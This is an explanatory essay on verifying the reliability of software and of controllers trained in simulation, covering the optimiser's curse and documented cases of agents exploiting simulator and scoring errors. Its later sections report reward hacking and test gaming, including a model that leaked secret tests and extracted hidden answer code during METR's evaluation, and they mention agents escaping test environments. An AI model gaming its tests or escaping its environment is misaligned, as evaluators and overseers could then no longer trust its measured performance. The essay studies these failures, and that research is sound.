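When several programs vote on each command, their failures can't be assumed to be independent, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. If failures were independent, and three programs each failed once in a million runs, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

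### What a simulated hour is worth

Computers have become much faster since 1993, which changes part of the argument. A thousand simulators, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that very extensive testing on emulators is now feasible, but say other doubts then become more important.

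Split the real failure rate into two parts,

λ = λₛ + λₘ,

where λₛ is the rate of failures that the simulator would reproduce and λₘ is the rate of those it would miss. Simulated tests provide evidence only about λₛ. If a sticking actuator that nobody modelled causes a failure once in a million hours, three billion perfect simulated hours would leave the software a thousand times worse than required. Showing from flight alone that λₘ is below one in a billion hours would take the same three billion hours in real aircraft.

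The simulator must also produce conditions about as often as they occur in real operation. If strong gusts occur in one real landing in 100 but only one simulated landing in 10,000, the tests will understate the rate of gust-related failures by a factor of 100. Engineers can simulate dangerous conditions more often and correct for this when they calculate the failure rate, but they need to know the real frequency to make the correction.

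A program must also determine whether each simulated flight succeeded, because no person can watch billions of hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini count the program's trustworthiness among the remaining doubts. If it checks only whether the aircraft landed on the runway, it will pass a flight that overloaded the fin.

Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, adds that faster testing cannot find an error in the original specification when the specification and the tests leave out the same feature of the real world. The specification of Ariane 5's inertial unit, for example, left out the rocket's trajectory.

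### Judging the process or the result

For software, regulators accept a disciplined process of reviews, analysis and tests instead of three billion hours of testing, and they require more discipline where failures would be more dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini object that this replaces a requirement nobody can verify with a process that does not show the software meets it. They were writing about DO-178B, but its successor, DO-178C, does not prescribe a test of the final failure rate either.

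The evidence that good processes produce ultra-reliable software is thin. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten products and all ten have met their target. Under the simple assumptions in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, including no prior knowledge of the method, the chance that the next product will meet its target is 11/12, or 92 per cent, which is well short of near-certainty. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had collected little data on how well its practices worked, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

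NASA's simulation standard is open to a similar complaint. Slides from NASA (2010) quote the standard's statement that its original credibility scale "does not purport to measure credibility". The scale rated the results and the rigour of the work behind them, on the premise that more rigorous work is generally more believable. The validation factor compares the model with reality, so the criticism applies more strongly to the factors for review and management. When NASA asked its ten centres about adopting the standard in 2008, five objected.

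Defenders of the current approach can point to the service record. Bishop assumes that realistic tests can demonstrate a dangerous failure rate of about one in 10,000 hours, that an aircraft has 100 critical systems, and that the world's jet airliners fly 50 million hours a year. If the systems were only as reliable as the tests could show, and every dangerous failure were fatal, there would be 500,000 fatal accidents a year. When he wrote, there were actually about 40 airliner accidents a year from all causes. Even if avionics had caused all 40, the rate would be only eight accidents per billion system-hours.

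So something in the process works much better than tests alone can prove. The record does not show which part, and because it is an average, it could hide one bad system among 100 good ones. It also counts accidents rather than failures, so it leaves out software failures where a pilot or a backup saved the aircraft. Above all, as Bishop notes, nobody can know a system's record until it is in service.

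Littlewood and Strigini suggest in their later paper that process evidence may support a different claim, that the software contains no faults. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, and software without faults has a failure rate of zero. An assessor might then argue for 95 per cent confidence that a program is perfect, which is easier than arguing for a particular tiny failure rate. For a trained policy, however, the assessor would first need a definition of perfect behaviour, and a reward function is seldom precise enough to serve as one.

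Bishop proposes counting the fact that engineers correct faults after they appear. If N dangerous faults remain, each failure has a probability p_fix of leading to a successful correction, and each failure has a probability p_acc of causing an accident, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet is at most

N × p_acc / p_fix.

His estimates of one fault, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident and a 1-in-10 chance of a correction give a result of 0.01 accidents. This assumes that the airlines ground the fleet after each dangerous failure until engineers have tried to fix the fault. If the aircraft keep flying for three months during each attempt, the figure rises to 0.021. Because the basic formula does not contain the failure rate, a simulator's error in that rate does not affect the result, provided that N includes faults in the specification.

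The formula depends heavily on N, which is a guess, and assumes that corrections introduce no new faults, which is doubtful when the correction is retraining a policy. Bishop acknowledges that regulators do not accept this kind of argument and that the first passengers could face a higher risk than later ones. Littlewood and Strigini would rather have society decide openly whether to accept such a risk, with a less strict target at the start of a system's life, than have engineers claim more than their evidence supports.

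## Why optimisation magnifies simulator error

A finished program has a fixed rate of failures that the simulator misses, even if that rate is unknown. Training can raise the rate by favouring behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Theory can bound the gap between simulated and real scores, and it also explains why the simulated score tends to be too high for a policy chosen on the basis of that score.

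### How small errors add up

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proved what researchers now call the simulation lemma, which compares the value of a policy π in the real system with its value in a simulator. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the simulator calculates rewards exactly. Let V(π) be the policy's expected total reward in reality, discounted by γ as before, and let V̂(π) be the same total in the simulator.

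The transition error e measures how badly the simulator predicts the next state. For a given state and action, the total variation distance is the largest difference between the real and simulated probabilities of any set of next states. The error e is the largest such distance over all states and actions. In its modern form, the lemma is

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ γe / (1 − γ)².

At each step, the simulator sends at most a fraction e of the probability to the wrong states. Each unit of misplaced probability can change the remaining reward by at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest total possible. Adding up these changes over all steps, with the discount, gives the bound.

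If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.001, the limit is 9.9 out of a possible 100. For an agent that acts ten times a second, this discount puts most of the weight on rewards in the next ten seconds, so one misplaced transition in a thousand can lower its score over that time by a tenth. An error of up to r in each reward adds at most r/(1 − γ).

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the exact worst case, which is 9.0 in this example. The older formula overstates the worst case over long periods because it can count the same misplaced probability more than once. With γ at 0.999 and the same e, it gives 999 out of 1,000, while the true worst case is about 500.

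The worst case can be illustrated with a flight in which the simulated aircraft stays under control forever and earns 1 point per step, while the real one has a 1-in-1,000 chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. The simulated value is 100 and the real value is 91.

Lobel and Parr also show that the policy that performs best in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in reality by up to twice the bound, because simulator error may make the first policy look better than it is and the second look worse.

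The lemma requires e to hold in every state and action the policy can reach, and tests at selected manoeuvres do not establish this. Suppose engineers describe an aircraft by six quantities, each at ten levels, and allow ten control settings. That makes 10 million combinations. A hundred recorded manoeuvres that each passed through 1,000 different combinations would cover at most 1 per cent of them and would not supply a value of e for the rest.

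A more exact version of the lemma appears in a university lecture by Jamieson, in *CSE 542*. Written out for a single starting state, it is

V(π) − V̂(π) = γ Σ n̂(s, a) Δ(s, a),

where n̂(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s in the simulator. Δ(s, a) is the amount of real future reward that the simulator's wrong prediction of the next state leaves out, and is negative when the prediction is too favourable. An error therefore matters in proportion to how often the policy meets it. A crew that spends a thousandth of its time in a badly modelled condition may hardly notice, but a policy that has learned to stay there suffers a thousand times the error, other things being equal.

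### The optimiser's curse

The simulation lemma allows errors in either direction. Selection makes them lopsided, an effect that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied in decisions based on estimated values. Suppose that k policies all have the same real value v, and that the simulated score of policy i is

v + σZᵢ,

where the Zᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No individual score is biased. But an engineer who picks the highest score picks the largest error, so on average the winner scores too high by

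σ × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

Among three policies, the expected largest error is 0.85 standard deviations, an example worked out in the paper that EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes. It rises to about 1.5 among 10 policies, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. The growth is slow because the largest of k errors is roughly the size that one draw in k would exceed, and large normal errors quickly become rare.

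If all the policies are equally good, the engineer is disappointed but loses nothing by choosing the top scorer. The choice does harm when the real values differ. Suppose one safe policy is worth 90 points and the simulator scores it correctly, while many dangerous policies are worth 70 and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. Among 1,000 dangerous policies, the highest score will average about 86, so the safe policy usually wins. Among a million, the highest score will average about 94, so the engineer will almost certainly choose a dangerous policy, even though the simulator has not changed.

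The optimiser's curse weakens when good policies are far better than bad ones. Smith and Winkler recalculated their figures because of an error in their simulation model, and their published correction (2007) confirms that the expected disappointment falls as the alternatives' real values move further apart.

Errors are seldom independent in practice, since two policies that use the rudder in nearly the same way benefit from nearly the same mistake. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the winner's average advantage from luck shrinks to

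σ√(1 − ρ) × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₖ)].

If the simulator's errors for different policies have a correlation of 0.99, a million policies give an overestimate of about 0.5 standard deviations, instead of the 4.9 expected when the errors are independent. A million small variations on one policy are therefore much less dangerous than a million different policies. However, the error that all the policies share remains. It may average zero over many hypothetical simulators, but an engineer usually has only one, and can't find an error that affects every policy equally by comparing policies inside it.

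Assuming normally distributed errors also makes the simulator look better than it is. If a simulator leaves out the possibility of the fin breaking, its error always favours violent use of the rudder. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out that earlier work had shown the curse only when a model's errors come purely from random noise. Its examples are decisions such as which patients to treat, but the source of the errors matters for simulators too, because more data can average out noise but cannot add a force missing from the equations.

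Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If policies of this kind usually earn 60 points in reality, with a standard deviation of 5, and the simulator's errors also have a standard deviation of 5, an engineer should expect a policy that scores 80 in the simulator to earn 70 in reality. If the two standard deviations are right, the chosen policy will perform as forecast on average, but estimating them takes real flights. When the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation for every policy, the correction doesn't change the ranking, so the engineer chooses the same policy but expects less from it.

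### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore and colleagues apply the same idea to training on several simulators. Let ξ stand for physical quantities such as mass, friction and delay, and let J(θ, ξ) be the expected score of a policy with settings θ in a simulator with those quantities. An engineer draws n simulators at random and trains for the best average score Ĵₙ(θ) across them. The simulation optimisation bias is

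E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)],

where both maximums are over θ. The first term is the best score that training finds on the sample, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score that any policy could achieve over the whole range of simulators. The bias can never be negative, because training can adapt to the accidents of a particular sample, and its average size falls as n grows.

Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus, doesn't know which, and must set the spring to keep the shot as low as possible. With a sample of 30 randomly drawn planets, the best result on that sample was about 0.9 metres too optimistic.

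Researchers cannot calculate the bias directly in a real problem, so they estimate a related performance gap. They train a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then train reference policies further on fresh sets and measure how much better the references do than the candidate on those sets. A large gap means the candidate has fitted its own simulators too closely, so they start training again with more simulators. They stop when a statistical upper limit on the gap falls below a chosen threshold.

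Policies trained in simulation were tested on two laboratory machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. A policy trained on a single model using the manufacturer's figures solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, it succeeded in 2 of 40 attempts with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. Policies trained on varied simulators succeeded in most attempts.

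This is clear evidence that a good score in one model can be a poor guide to performance on the real machine, even a simple one. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because the single-model policy may have exploited an error or may have been too finely tuned to cope with ordinary differences in friction. An older method that also varied the simulator transferred in most attempts too, so the results support varying the simulator more than they support the new stopping rule.

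### Pilots and learning agents

The same simulator can be safe for a pilot and misleading for an agent, for reasons that go beyond the number of attempts.

| | Airline pilot | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | Tens of hours over several years | Often millions of steps or more |
| Prior skill | Knows how real aircraft respond | Often starts with random actions |
| Breadth of actions | Small variations on taught procedures | Anything the simulator accepts |
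| Aims | Passing the check, but also staying alive and employed | The reward |
| Strange successes | An instructor can reject them | They count unless somebody excludes them |

ICAO's model programme gives a pilot 48 hours in a simulator over three years. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a set of 15 policies for 20 million simulated steps so that a robot arm could learn to push a puck across a table. At the arm's rate of eight decisions a second, those steps would take about 29 days of continuous operation.

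The variety of attempts probably matters more than this difference in their number. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot tries 500 variations on a recovery and the simulator's errors on them have a correlation of 0.99. The best variation will look too good by about 0.3 standard deviations. If the 500 attempts were varied enough to lower the correlation to 0.5, the figure would be 2.1. For an agent that tries a million policies with that same correlation, it is 3.4. In this example, more than half the difference between pilot and agent comes from the greater variety of the agent's attempts.

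Prior skill keeps a pilot's attempts similar to one another and provides a check from outside the simulator. A pilot who levels the wings by stamping on alternate pedals may feel that a real aircraft would not withstand it. This check can fail, as it did for the first officer of Flight 587. Engineers can give an agent a similar start by training it to imitate recorded flights, but further training for reward may move its behaviour away from those flights.

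An instructor's judgement is also useful because it doesn't come from the simulator's score. Engineers can review an agent's finished policy this way, but they can watch only a few of its flights. If they retrain the agent after each objection, they begin to select for behaviour that the reviewer fails to notice. The reviewer can also be wrong, as American Airlines' instructors were when they taught pilots to rely on the rudder.

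A better reward can include some of the missing aims. For example, penalising heavy loads on the fin encourages the agent to fly gently, but only if the simulator calculates those loads.

### Pessimism where data are thin

One response to the optimiser's curse is to assign low value to conditions that nobody has measured. Kearns and Singh's algorithm already did this strictly. It treats a state as known only after trying every action there many times. Its model merges all other states into one that gives no reward and has no exit. Because real rewards are never negative, a policy's value in this model is a lower limit on its real value, apart from a small estimation error.

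The number of tries required in each state grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so doubling the states requires 16 times as many tries in each. Kearns and Singh's proof also relies on the agent deliberately visiting unknown states when it cannot otherwise do well. An aircraft designer would want to keep the pessimism about unknown states but avoid visiting them.

A milder rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and chooses the policy with the highest value of

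V̂(π) − k × u(π),

where u(π) is the standard error of the policy's score and k sets the degree of caution. If every policy's simulated score is too high by at most k × u(π), the chosen policy will earn at least its penalised score in reality. The more policies the agent considers, the larger k has to be. With independent normal errors, 95 per cent confidence requires a k of about 1.6 for one policy chosen in advance, but about 5.3 for a million.

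Even a well-chosen penalty may not select the policy a cautious person would want. *Policy Learning with Confidence* (2025) gives an example in which one policy has the highest expected utility, but no value of k makes the rule select it, because k would have to be both at most 1 and at least 1.5.

The more serious assumption is that somebody knows where the simulator is unreliable. An aircraft model can have plenty of data on angle of attack and still leave out fin loads, so u(π) would be small for a policy that breaks the fin. Pessimism can also be dangerous in an emergency. If an untested manoeuvre and a crash both score zero, the agent has no reason to try the manoeuvre when every tested action leads to a crash.

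### Training on several models

Varying the simulator makes it harder for the agent to exploit an error in any one version. If the rudder is too strong in some versions and too weak in others, a policy that depends on a strong rudder will do badly on average. With enough versions, the simulation optimisation bias becomes very small.

That guarantee holds only if the real machine falls within the range of simulators. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can ensure this for a real system, and that researchers had no way to estimate how a policy would transfer to a system outside the range. They suspected that the real pole was harder to balance because of wear in a plastic gear, which their simulators left out. Similarly, varying the rudder strength across a thousand simulators does not prepare a policy for a broken fin if the fin is unbreakable in all of them.

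When Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a robot arm in simulation, they varied the friction of the simulated table and added noise to the observations, but the resulting policies still could not push the real puck to the edge.

Variation can also reduce performance. In Muratore and colleagues' simulated tests, the older method lost some of its score under normal conditions but did better under difficult ones, such as low friction. An airline might accept that trade-off for an emergency controller, but perhaps not for an autopilot that flies every day.

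### Transferring the exploration

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose learning to explore in the simulator and then learning the task itself in reality. They start from a version of the simulation lemma for episodes of H steps, in which the policy that is best in the simulator loses at most 2H²e in reality. For 100 steps and an e of 0.001, that bound is 20 points out of 100. To do better, the agent needs real data from the places where the simulator is wrong, which that policy may never visit.

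One example resembles a combination lock. The agent must choose the same action at every step to reach the state that matters, and the simulator is correct until the last step, where it wrongly makes a different route look better. An agent that follows the simulator's best policy, with occasional random actions, needs a number of real episodes that grows like 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, or about a million for 20 steps. A policy trained in the simulator to reach many different states gets to the end of the lock quickly, so the agent can discover the error.

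The theorem behind this method makes demanding assumptions. The real and simulated transitions must both depend on a limited number of features, d, and some policy must be able to reach every direction of the simulated features. The agent also needs a family of functions rich enough to represent the values it has to learn. Finally, the simulator's error must satisfy

e ≤ λ / (64dHA³),

where A is the number of actions and λ measures how easily policies can reach the hardest features. With 10 features, λ can be at most 0.1. For 100 steps and three actions, e would then have to be below about 6 in 100 million. The number of real episodes that the theorem calls for grows with the sixteenth power of H, so doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 65,536.

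These figures come from a worst-case proof, and the method did much better in practice. After further learning on the real robot, the agents that used exploratory policies solved the puck task in all six runs, while those that started from the simulator's best policy failed in all six. The experiment was small and covered only one task, but a difference this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

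The theorem assumes that every real episode ends with a reset, whatever the agent did. That is reasonable for a puck on a table, which a person can put back in the middle. A crashed aircraft can't be reset, so trying exploratory policies on a real one brings back the danger that simulation was supposed to remove, unless something else prevents a fatal action.

### What ordinary flight data leave out

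Real data can also correct an optimistic forecast without deliberate exploration. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) chooses a policy without using the test outcomes, then reweights those outcomes as if the chosen policy had produced them. If the old policy took an action one time in ten, each outcome of that action counts ten times. This avoids the winner's curse in the evaluation, but it works only for actions that the old policy sometimes took, which rules out manoeuvres that airline pilots never fly.

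Updating the simulator with data from its own policy's flights can also leave errors undetected. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that were once accurate but no longer match a changing system. A shopkeeper who sells out every day learns that the usual order was not too large, but not whether a larger one would also have sold. If the response to an untried action keeps changing, the loss from ignoring the change can grow with the square of the time. Changes in situations that the system never reaches cannot be detected from its data.

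If the simulator makes an aircraft manoeuvre look better than it is, the agent will use it and the error will show up in flight, possibly as an accident. An error that makes a manoeuvre look worse than it is may remain for years, because the agent will avoid that manoeuvre.

Parikh and colleagues compare ordinary updating, continuous exploration, and randomised experiments run on a few units for a fixed time. In their simulation of vending machines, no method beat the original policy by more than a few per cent when stocking mistakes were cheap. When mistakes were expensive and demand had changed at many machines, the experiments did best in most cases. Running an experiment on only a few machines also limits the damage if the action being tested turns out to be worse.

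One method caps the loss from an experiment with a budget, but it calculates that loss in the updated simulator. The proof that the budget limits the real loss applies only when the system has not changed. An operator who runs an experiment because a change in the system may have made the simulator wrong therefore has no guarantee if that change has happened, and one bad experiment can destroy an aircraft.

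## Experiments in which learning agents exploited simulators

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the equipment that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller decides how hard to brake the drums. An evolutionary program tests many controllers in a simulator, copies the ones with the best scores, changes the copies at random and repeats. Feldt expected a good controller to take many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

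The simulator gave a better score when the forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot were low, but a force too large for the computer's number format rolled over to zero. For example, using invented numbers, if the format held values from 0 to 65,535, the simulator would record a force of 30,000 correctly but a force of 65,536 as 0, the gentlest landing possible. The evolved controllers braked so violently that they triggered this error. A number also outgrew its format by accident on Ariane 5, but in this case the search selected the controllers that caused the error.

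Feldt became suspicious because the scores were too good and came too soon. This led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs, much as the testers of ACAS X later used a learning agent to look for collisions.

### Free energy and missing noise

Karl Sims had met similar problems in 1994, when he evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His first simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant during each time step. For a part that vibrates like a weight on a spring, at ω radians per second with steps of h seconds, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

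1 + (ωh)².

If ωh is 0.01, ten steps add only 0.1 per cent to the energy. If it is 0.5, ten steps multiply the energy by about nine. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and used the energy this created to shoot through the water. Other creatures learned to jump by knocking two of their own corners together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes video outtakes of creatures finding unexpected ways to cheat.

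In a later experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the creatures could affect the simulator's accuracy. To save computing time, the program used longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures evolved to have only a few cells, so their feet sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed the feet out, and the creatures used these pushes to vibrate across the floor.

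None of these creatures had to work outside a computer. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested evolved controllers on a real wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They based their simulator on measurements of the robot's sensors and motors, then evolved controllers with three levels of random noise. At each level, they ran the evolution five times on each of two tasks and scored how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10.

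| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Driving towards a lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulation without noise, one controller went round the room forever by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on its blind side. In a simulation with too much noise, another controller drove forward only when both light sensors gave a strong reading at once, which happened because the extra noise sometimes raised both readings. The real robot mostly jittered from side to side and occasionally backed away from the lamp.

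The marks were subjective, and marks within a single group of five differed by as much as 5 points, so the averages are only rough evidence. The two failures are more convincing because Jakobi and colleagues could explain how each controller depended on the wrong amount of noise. The failures also show that making a simulator more random doesn't always make it safer.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The researchers identified six phases of strategy as each team adapted to the other. Hiders built shelters, and seekers used ramps to get over the walls. Seekers later learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move themselves and a box they were gripping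 even when they were not touching the ground. The score was correct, since the seekers did find the hiders, but nobody could ride a real box this way.

### Wrong physics and wrong scores

Other exploits would work just as well in the real world, because the mistake is in the score. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten seconds, some evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. He had wanted creatures that could walk. More accurate physics would not have helped, since a falling tower does move quickly, so he had to let each creature settle before he began to reward its movement.

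*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* puts this distinction into mathematics. Let J(π) be a policy's value in reality and Ĵ(π) its value in a simulator with the right reward but the wrong physics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls the simulator exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The corresponding definition of reward hacking compares two rewards under the same physics. Whenever the wrong physics ranks two policies in the wrong order, somebody could write a wrong reward that makes the same mistake in the real world. But wrong physics can't always reproduce a mistake caused by a wrong reward. For example, if an agent earns points only for pressing a particular button, the designer may have chosen the wrong button, but no error in the physics can change the ranking.

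The paper also proves that exploitable errors are essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large, continuous range of policies. This is less serious than it sounds, because the definition requires only that one pair of policies be ranked in the wrong order, and those could be two poor policies that no training program would ever choose.

A flight test would reveal an error in the simulator's physics, because the policy's score falls when it flies a real aircraft. If the scoring rule is wrong, the score may stay high in flight, so somebody has to notice that the aircraft is doing the wrong thing.

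### Policies that improved only in the model

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, could measure exploitation directly. In each round, an agent collected 3,000 steps of experience in the "real" environment, or 6,000 if it controlled a humanoid. A neural network learned from these data to predict the next state, and the agent then improved its policy on batches of 50,000 steps predicted by the network. The "real" environment was itself a physics simulator, so the experimenters could easily compare the network's predictions with what happened.

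With a single network, a simulated swimmer's predicted performance rose by the end of each round while its real performance fell. Kurutach and colleagues explain that training leads the policy towards situations with little data, where the network makes mistakes in the policy's favour. They had set aside a third of the data to check the network, but this did not prevent the problem because it tested predictions only in situations like those already visited, and the policy then moved into different ones.

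Their remedy was to train several networks on the same data, each with different starting values and the data in a different order. At every imagined step, the program picked one network at random to predict what happened next, so a policy could not rely on the mistakes of one network. After every five updates, the program tested the policy in each network separately. If fewer than 70 per cent of the networks showed an improvement, it allowed a few more updates and ended the round if the policy did not recover.

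Five networks worked better than one, and performance kept improving with 10 and 20. The method matched the best methods that did not use a learned model, with about a hundredth as much real experience. Averaging the networks' predictions was less effective, and in one task it led to performance falling again late in training, probably because the average hid the networks' disagreement.

Like varied simulators, though, networks trained on the same data may all share a mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it.

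### World models trained on success

Robotics researchers now use much larger learned simulators, called world models, some of which predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Happy Path* that these models are trained mostly on successful demonstrations. Their predictions fail when, for example, a robot mistimes its grasp and the object slips or tips over.

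Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured the problem by altering successful demonstrations, for example by making a simulated robot let go too early or grip too weakly. They then ran the altered actions to check whether the task failed. On one set of tasks, a released world model rated 79 per cent of 484 confirmed failures as successes. It gave a random success a higher value than a random failure only about half the time, no better than guessing.

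Training the model further on these altered attempts lowered the rate from 79 to 30 per cent, and three other models trained in the same way had rates of 30 to 43 per cent. The first model now ranked a success above a failure 74 per cent of the time. But it rejected 38 per cent of real successes, compared with 31 per cent for a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary data.

A low rate of false successes can be misleading. On another set of tasks, the released model rated fewer than 3 per cent of failures as successes, but only because it rated almost everything as a failure, including more than 99 per cent of the successes. The extra training hardly changed this.

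A model trained further only on successes predicted something closer to success for 27 of 30 failed attempts by a physical robot arm to pick up a cup. Two models trained on altered attempts did so for 10 and 12 of the 30. In a matched comparison in simulation, altered demonstrations taught a model to separate success from failure much better than the robot's own fresh failures did. Xu and colleagues had designed the altered demonstrations to show how a different action from the same starting point changes the result.

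Other evidence on world models is mixed. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found substantial gaps in how well seven world models reproduced the ways robot policies fail. In contrast, *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) shows a model that was adapted only with successful demonstrations but still produced realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. The two findings are compatible because we can't tell from a few good examples how often the model shows a success where the robot would fail.

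*GreenWAM* (2026) suggests that the errors are concentrated in unfamiliar scenes. In 19 of 20 sampled failures in familiar scenes, its robot policy predicted the outcome correctly but chose the wrong action. In scenes the experimenters had varied at random, 13 of 20 failures came from misperceiving the scene.

These experiments measure errors that an agent could exploit, but not how often training leads it to exploit them. Still, if a model predicts success in most cases that would really end in failure, an agent that practises in it gets little feedback that would teach it to avoid those failures.

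### Robots that satisfied the camera

Many robot tasks have no reliable program for judging success, so researchers use a neural network to score the camera images. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy trained on such a score got better at its task, but it also more often performed the right action on the wrong object, such as opening a different drawer. When the experimenters instead trained it on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, success rose without this side effect. Since only the score differed, this is strong evidence that the score caused the problem. The problem would have been easy to miss, because the success rate was rising and the network still distinguished successes from failures in general.

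*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more obvious case. A robot was being trained to assemble a nut, using scores from a general-purpose model that interprets images and text. The scores rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

Policies trained on flawed scores can fail without exploiting them. *SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes policies that fail despite high scores from those that fail with low scores. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 did the scoring, most failures were exploitative. With a purpose-built scorer, more of the failures came from scores that were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

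### When a coding agent cheats on the test

Programs that write code can exploit a faulty score too. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which used evolution to repair software and scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others.

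Language-model agents, which use a text-generating AI model to carry out computer tasks, can find similar faults. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship model OpenAI introduced in June 2026 (*GPT-5.6 Preview System Card*, 2026). In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and the code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

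METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test includes more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol's result depended heavily on how the evaluators counted the attempts in which it cheated.

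| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure would be too low if Sol could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting every cheating attempt as a success assumes that Sol could have solved all of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. None of the three methods can correct for undetected cheating.

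The task here involves no physics, so the fault is in the scorer or in the barriers that should keep its answers secret. The later cases in which agents got out of their test environments and reached real systems are a separate and more serious problem.

### What makes exploitation likely

The stories about evolution are weak evidence of how common exploitation is. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising cases, so simulators that worked as expected went unreported, and they chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Jakobi and colleagues found that every controller they tested on the real robot behaved at least somewhat as it had in simulation. Most of the policies that Muratore and colleagues trained on varied simulators also worked on laboratory machines, and other learned controllers have flown real aircraft.

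The best-supported warning sign is a search that can move far from the available data, as the swimmer's policy did. Feldt's controllers could also command forces that no real equipment would produce. Limiting the braking pressure might have prevented the overflow, but would not have corrected the calculation.

Exploitation also seems more likely when the intended solution is hard and the exploit is easy. Falling over takes less coordination than walking, and returning an empty list takes less code than sorting the original list. This would explain why Feldt's exploit appeared so early, though we can't tell from one anecdote how much the difficulty mattered. A better test would be to put a known error into a simulator, vary the difficulty of the intended task, and count how often agents learn to exploit the error.

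*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a scorer that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish careful reasoning from a guess with an invented explanation. In experiments on models that handle both images and text, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found more exploitation when rewards depended only on the outcome and when the line between right and wrong answers was unclear.

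Those experiments also found less exploitation in larger models, though it did not disappear. Yet Sol, a flagship model, had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The two results are hard to compare because one comes from controlled training on questions about images and the other from a finished model working on long coding tasks. METR also believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so differences between the tests may explain part of the gap.

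## Flight tests of controllers trained in simulation

In December 2022, programs trained in simulation began flying the X-62A VISTA over California. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter jet that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft.

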